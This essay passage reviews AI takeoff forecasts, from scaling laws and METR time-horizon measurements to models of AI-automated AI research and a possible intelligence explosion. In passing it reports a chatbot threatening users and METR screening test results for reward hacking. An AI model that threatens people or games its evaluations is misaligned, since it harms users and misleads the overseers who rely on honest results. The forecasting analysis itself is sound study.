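OpenAI had a reason to expect a larger GPT-2 to be better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the *loss* of each. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means *p* was typically about *e*⁻³, or 5%.

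When data and computing power were plentiful, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* in a simple way:

*L* = (constant / *N*)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. A loss of 3 falls to about 2.85, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 5.0% to 5.8%. These gains are small, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, but the gains were very regular. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so this relationship predicts a loss about 30% lower, and GPT-3's results stayed close to the trend.

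The details of a model's design mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed only slightly. Yudkowsky had complained in 2006 that people dwelt on hardware because its progress was easy to plot. Now they could plot part of the progress of AI itself, and a company could estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

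The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, because the slope can change between settings. The original advice on how to allocate computing power needed correcting. Kaplan's team thought that a model eight times as large needed only about five times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that data should grow as fast as the model, and its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing power.

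### Sudden abilities

Loss is an average over a whole text, so it can fall steadily while a particular skill appears abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where they called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores began to climb at 13 billion parameters. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better.

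Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in a model's size halves its chance of getting a token wrong. With these invented numbers, the scores would be:

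| Relative size of model | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

All-or-nothing scoring can make a small language model appear to have no ability at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores improved smoothly as model size increased, instead of jumping sharply. In a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

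The jump can still matter to users, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Later results are mixed on whether people can predict such jumps. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. But larger models had been getting worse at a test of judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with partial credit, so careful marking removes many of the jumps but not all.

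People were already arguing about what this meant for takeoff. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an exchange that began when Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an older trend on a standard test of text prediction. Gwern, a writer who followed scaling closely, answered that nobody could have used the trend to predict when a model would become useful. Gwern said that a model scoring 0.95 on the test was a toy, one scoring 0.90 was still largely useless, and one scoring 0.80 was useful. Yudkowsky asked what it meant to expect gradual progress if nobody knew how the smooth curves related to the abilities people cared about. Christiano offered to predict benchmark scores, jobs and income instead, and said Yudkowsky should propose a measure if he didn't like those.

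Christiano's account of human evolution helps explain the jumps. He had expected AI to avoid evolution's abrupt side effects, because developers aim directly at usefulness. But GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, and its ability to do arithmetic was a side effect. In this respect, its training resembled evolution more than he had expected AI development to.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

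Most tests are too easy or too hard to measure progress over many years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measured tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). One task, saying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run much faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent more than 2,500 hours attempting the tasks, and each AI then tried each task about eight times.

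The researchers fitted a curve to each AI's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the AI's chance of success is 50%, so METR calls *h* its 50% *time horizon*. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. An AI's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the factor is five, o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

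The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an AI usually needs much less time. It also averages over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

The table below shows how far the horizon has grown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's two Claude models, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

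| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or slightly more than tripled each year. Faisal reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* had already found a tenfold rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

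The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Few of the tasks are very long, so the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

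A larger problem is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can mark. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, but the staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

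Even with these doubts, the record is hard to reconcile with a sudden emergence of general AI. AI Impacts' way of counting jumps doesn't help much here, because it counts only jumps of more than ten years of progress at once. With a doubling time of 207 days, that means a 200,000-fold increase. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon would have risen about 72,000-fold, which is only nine years of progress, so the jump would not have counted. The long series of models in between is better evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by that August. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

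### Insight or computing power

Yudkowsky had expected the decisive step to be an understanding of intelligence, with larger computers playing a small part. OpenAI built GPT-3 without such a theory, using a general learning method of the sort he had called "generic" and a huge amount of text and computing power. In 2008 he suspected that the right program could make an ordinary desktop computer roughly as capable as a person. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have taken a 2008 desktop roughly 200,000 years. A far more efficient program may still be possible, but companies did not need one to build models like GPT-3.

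He was right to warn in 2006 that more computing power would let people build AI from methods they didn't understand. Engineers can inspect every parameter of a language model but usually can't explain how it reached an answer.

New ideas continued to improve language models, though mostly in small steps. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months since 2012. This resembles Hanson's view that progress comes from a few key insights and very many small ones, which add up across a large community.

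The best candidate for a key insight is the transformer, a new architecture. Older language networks read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones, and it can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits modern chips. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with an older design and found that the old one kept up near the start of a passage but fell behind later on. Without the transformer, scaling would probably have brought smaller gains. But the change was not sudden, secret or limited to one developer. Google published the design openly, as a translation program that beat the best previous systems by a modest margin, and GPT-3 came after three more years of scaling.

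Reasoning training is harder to classify as either a new architecture or scaling. The model writes out an attempt at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The network is still a transformer, so its basic design hasn't changed. But the method involves more than scaling, because the model learns from its own attempts as well as from text, and it uses more computing power each time it answers.

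Reasoning models brought large gains on problems whose answers are easy to check. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most of its measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. It found no speedup on one measure, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

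Models still depend heavily on writing out their working. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what they can do without it, on 43 sets of questions. GPT-5.5 had 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR's time horizons are far longer. On METR's measure, reasoning training made the trend steeper without producing a single great leap, although someone who expected AI to leap ahead once researchers found a missing ingredient could reasonably point to it.

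### A hidden team or several large rivals

The first GPT fit the early picture of a small team. Four people wrote the paper on it, and hardly anyone outside AI research noticed. But scaling soon became too expensive for such a team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky had once imagined investors giving $100 million to an impressive prototype.

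OpenAI, the leading company, also could not get far ahead of its competitors. It became more secretive, as a local takeoff would require, but this gained it only months. It stopped publishing the details of its designs with GPT-4, and it hid o1's full working from users. Google and Anthropic still took only about a year to release models comparable to GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched o1 on several tests after only four months and published both its method and its model, R1.

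Yudkowsky had thought that AIs would struggle to learn from one another because each would represent the world in its own way. For language models, ordinary text worked well enough as a common format. DeepSeek improved smaller models from Meta and Alibaba by training them on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, without having to translate one model's internal concepts into another's.

Hanson was therefore closer on leaks, copying and how small the leads would be, but further off on who would compete. Yudkowsky had said Hanson expected many specialised AIs that would trade knowledge as an economy does. Instead, a handful of companies each sold general models that could translate, write programs and answer legal questions. Their competition is evidence only about the years so far, because a lead of a few months would matter much more if progress became much faster.

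### Warning before powerful AI

Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots while the systems still made obvious mistakes. If AI had emerged suddenly, most people would have first encountered it when it was already dangerous. Yudkowsky had not expected many small, visible failures before superintelligence, but there have been many. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users and told one that it loved him. METR has people check its test results for reward hacking.

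This gave safety researchers a chance to study systems that resemble the more capable ones to come, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had hoped a slow takeoff would. It also brought many more people into the field. Those who argued for preparing early for a fast takeoff had assumed that such help would not arrive.

The warning was much less precise than one might assume from a smooth graph, because people could see that models were improving but often could not tell what the next one would do or how soon. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative. If a specialist who follows the trend closely can be wrong about the next few months, people can know for years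 that models are improving and still not foresee a particular danger.

### Self-rewriting or training run by people

Leading language models gained their abilities through training that engineers controlled, not by rewriting their own programs as Yudkowsky's seed AI would have. Engineers choose the design and the data, train the model for weeks or months, test it and decide whether to release it. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

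Reasoning training has a small feedback loop, because a model that solves more problems produces more good examples to learn from. But people wrote the procedure that changes the model's parameters, and the model doesn't redesign it. By 2025 models were writing some of their developers' code, which is closer to the early idea of an AI that improves its own design.

The absence of self-rewriting counts against Yudkowsky's favoured route to human-level AI, as he said in 2008 it would. His stronger claim was that programmers could not push an AI smoothly through the human range and somewhat past it without an intelligence explosion. This is harder to judge, because the models did not move through that range evenly across tasks. By 2025 they were better than nearly everyone at competition mathematics but still failed at long projects an ordinary office worker could handle. Yudkowsky's scale,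 which puts the village idiot and Einstein close together, cannot represent a machine that is ahead of Einstein at one task and behind the village idiot at another.

MIRI also built safety research on the expectation of a fast takeoff. The mathematics in that research remains correct, but it did not describe the systems that people had to make safe. No leading model up to 2025 had to approve its own successor, because a company made that decision and relied on tests instead of proofs.

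### What the gradualists missed

Hanson expected whole-brain emulations to come before AI designed by people. His range for emulations only begins in about 2028, so it is too early to judge his date, but he was wrong about which approach would get ahead. By 2025 the largest brain that scientists had completely mapped was a fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A map of the connections is also still far from a working copy of the brain.

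Hanson thought people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand, as the staff of Cyc did. He was right that an AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but GPT-3 got it by predicting text. Yudkowsky's criticism that Cyc lacked the hidden machinery behind words has held up better than Hanson's defence of Cyc. Yet Yudkowsky didn't expect a neural network to develop such machinery simply by becoming larger.

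Christiano's expectations came closer to what happened. In 2016 he gave prosaic AI more than a 10% chance, and language models are the nearest thing to it so far. He did not say that predicting text would be the way to build it. According to Gwern, GPT-3 shocked nearly everyone who had dismissed simple scaling. The scaling laws predicted GPT-3's loss a few months in advance, but not its ability to learn new tasks from a few examples.

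Christiano also underestimated how fast revenue from AI coding assistants would grow. In 2021 he expected it to start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually, which would have brought it to at most about $160 million in 2025. In November 2025 Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, said that its annualized revenue alone had passed $1 billion. Christiano was right, though, that a series of gradually better assistants would come before anything more dramatic.

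Christiano's economic definition of takeoff remains untested. World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2025. Yudkowsky had expected growth to stay on trend until very late, and Christiano's four-year doubling of output could still lie ahead, so the growth rate so far is consistent with both views.

### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky found only one near-term forecast they disagreed on, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in early 2022, gives the forecasts they made in November 2021 for the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of those contests could win gold in it, and a 4% chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold, which Christiano later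 treated as exactly 16%.

In 2024 a DeepMind system scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, the gold threshold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary English and worked within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

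Neither model solved problem 6, that year's hardest under the rule Christiano had written in advance. DeepMind's system did solve problem 6 in 2024, when only five contestants managed it. Under his rule, though, the hardest was problem 3 if it was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. So the event he put at 4% did not occur at either contest, though in 2024 this was largely because of how he had defined it.

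Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so somebody who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano first suggested the twofold adjustment himself, then moved it to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong because neither man had thought about the question for long. Both had also considered gold unlikely, whereas one reader put it at 30% and another believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%.

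Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his chance of powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first increase is easy to justify, because the ability arrived sooner than he expected. He justified the second by arguing that a win would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social circumstances than on gradual, smooth scaling. He also wrote that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in programs that prove theorems. But the win came from reasoning models at two of the largest companies in a very crowded field, a year after another system had narrowly missed gold. Progress was fast, but the earlier near miss makes it poor evidence for a sudden takeoff.

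The bet was also a substitute for the questions that divided them. Yudkowsky said they settled on it only after he had named several things he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future, such as $10 trillion spent on training a single model, or a world economy that doubles within four years before the end. None of these could be settled by 2025. After the market resolved, one reader wrote that they had lost track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

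## Automated AI research and the return of fast-takeoff forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Language models that could write code for the companies that built them revived the idea of recursive self-improvement, this time without a seed AI that edits its own program. If a model can do the work of an AI researcher, a company can run thousands of copies of it to design, test and train a better model, and then give the better model the same job. Each round of improvement uses the company's chips, experiments and training runs.

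Garfinkel's distinction between a sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath implies that years of gradual progress don't rule out the latter. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months. But a small hidden team could hardly achieve this, because it would need an enormous number of chips.

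### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Using ten times as much computing power counts the same as finding methods that need a tenth as much. The length of a takeoff is the increase in effective compute it requires divided by how fast effective compute grows.

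Davidson guessed that an AI able to do every economic task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. Companies increase effective compute by spending more, buying better chips and finding better methods. As AI becomes able to do part of the research, it speeds up the work on chips and methods. Davidson's central estimate was that the takeoff would last about three years, so effective compute would grow about twentyfold a year on average.

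The size of the gap in effective compute is the hardest part to estimate. At the same average speed, a 100-fold gap would take 18 months to cross and a millionfold gap four and a half years. The model also assumes that more effective compute is enough, so it leaves out the possibility that someone suddenly discovers a missing ingredient. Even so, it implies a takeoff much faster than any previous economic change.

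### Returns on software research

Davidson's three-year takeoff forecast depends largely on people building and buying chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed and AI improved only software. Better software can spread to existing chips almost immediately, like the prompt neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy.

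Their key quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes is therefore multiplied by

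2^(1/*r*) / 2

This is less than 1 if *r* is greater than 1, so progress accelerates. If *r* is less than 1, the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |
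| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

An intelligence explosion in this sense can still be a slow takeoff. With *r* at 1.2, progress keeps accelerating, yet a thousandfold improvement takes three years. If the first doubling took one month instead, the same improvement would take about six months. So a forecast needs estimates of *r*, of how fast research would go at full automation, and of when good ideas will run out, because *r* will not stay constant forever.

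In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for *r*, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. Both probabilities are conditional on full automation and don't include an estimate of when that would happen.

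### Chips for experiments

The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as ideas. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research effort = √(labour × computing power)

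If the chips are fixed, doubling the labour now raises research effort by only about 41%. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) / √2 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, so the explosion fizzles. (Some estimates of *r* already allow for scarce chips, and those don't need this correction.)

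Eth and Davidson replied that AI researchers could choose experiments better, run more of them at small scale, and use more efficient software to fit more experiments on the same chips. The last point can fully answer the objection. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the labour and the number of experiments, research effort also doubles, and the threshold for *r* falls back to 1. But this works only if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as the latest one, more efficient software may produce a better model without allowing more experiments.

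Some methods do help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and much larger ones four times as efficient. Someone who compares the old and new designs only on the largest models will credit the researchers with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it needed the extra chips. This makes past software progress look greater than it would have been with a fixed number of chips, so the estimate of *r* is too high.

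Davidson accepts that this counts against a software intelligence explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for the scale of training to change much. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Evidence from inside the companies

By late 2026, people could start to check these models against real research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

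By contrast, METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

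If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. To show this, Cotra (2026) supposes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that growth in computing power and improvements in methods each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If labour and experiments are equally important, tripling research effort on the same chips takes nine times as much labour.

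Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. A company couldn't get the same effect by hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

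That extrapolation requires that AI is causing the faster progress and that the effect compounds. There is little public evidence that AI is the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Their figure also fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the data.

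The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointing out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Hardly anyone credits AI agents with the 2024 change, since agents were poor at the time. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, in which case each company sped up once and progress has not begun to compound.

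Public data also point to a single change of pace. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to April 2026, including a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. On the three measures that had sped up, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. But several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and the data ended before most of the period METR studied.

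Davidson took the METR assessment as evidence for an intelligence explosion, though not overwhelming evidence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first step now looked much stronger to him, but he changed his mind only slightly about the second. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless the supply of chips also grows faster. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

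Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more alarmed. He noted that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Naam compared the same scenario with work inside OpenAI and Google and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The scenario predicted that AI would finish tasks, at 80% reliability, more than a hundred times as long as those it actually finished at the two companies. The gap was growing because the length of tasks AI could finish at OpenAI had risen much more slowly between June and October than predicted.

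Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right about what they measured, since Mowshowitz relied mostly on tests with clear answers and Naam on messy research work. Whether AI can carry out the whole cycle of AI research depends more on the messy work, because choosing what to investigate and judging unclear results are much of a researcher's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of agents, lines of code and numbers of experiments, but a tenfold increase in code or experiments does not mean a tenfold increase in progress. It also finds that the agents' performance is uneven.

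In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. His remark can be reconciled with the October finding, because a company can depend heavily on AI and still progress at its old rate. Cotra's calculation shows that research needs more and more labour just to keep its pace as ideas get harder to find. AI could supply that labour without speeding up progress. The remark may also reflect newer models, but it came with no measurement, so it can't replace the October one.

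### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reasoning training and other later stages. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that pretraining supplies most of the intelligence that other methods then use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed that AI companies adopt this measure of text prediction as a shared standard for comparing models and setting safety limits.

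In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models since GPT-3.5. This is the same measure that earlier scaling laws described. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The authors fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year, and then rose by 17% a year.

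This is surprising because scaling laws predict that a steady increase in computing power will reduce loss by smaller and smaller amounts. Either something other than ordinary scaling must have changed, or the scaling itself must have sped up. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs.

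The results fit a sharp change of pace better than a discontinuity. Nine months at the new rate lowered the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken just over five years at the old rate. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and the improvement was spread over several models. However, the trend from 2022 to 2025 alone gave no reason to expect the change. The graph therefore supports the view that progress usually comes in steps that people can follow, but it doesn't support predicting those steps by extending a trend line.

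Two straight lines are also a crude description. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and the gains resumed with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might result from OpenAI's measurement method. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons. It also acknowledged that its code sample was small.

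Another reader thought that delayed work explained most of the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could have applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. If so, automated research had little to do with the acceleration, and progress will slow once the backlog is gone. Christiano had allowed for a very fast takeoff if people left some ability unused and then suddenly released it. A backlog of pretraining improvements would be a small example of such unused ability.

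Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and listed this omission among the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

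OpenAI's loss departed sharply from its trend in 2026, but two broad indexes of capability did not. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that this might explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered this only as a hypothesis. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a sevenfold faster fall in loss can't be taken to mean that AI capabilities improved seven times as fast.

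Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. In 2021 he had asked Christiano what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. OpenAI had now supplied a measure for that axis, loss, but it doesn't show when a model will be able to do a researcher's job. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

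### Byrnes and the undiscovered design

All these forecasts assume that takeoff will come from language models. Steve Byrnes thinks it will come from a new design instead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a scenario close to the early one, in which a small group finds such a design and reaches superintelligence before most people take it seriously.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Human brains have hardly changed since before farming, yet people have invented science, law and spacecraft without examples to copy. He infers that most of this comes from a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models lack it because they learn largely by imitating human writing. An AI that used this method might, like a child, need far less computing power and data than a language model.

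He expects very little research, perhaps zero to thirty person-years, to separate a version of the new design that seems irrelevant from one that is superintelligent. Until the design overtakes language models, companies will have little reason to spend money on it. By then, most of the work of making it capable will already be done. In this scenario the AI doesn't need to improve itself to cause a fast takeoff, although it might improve itself later.

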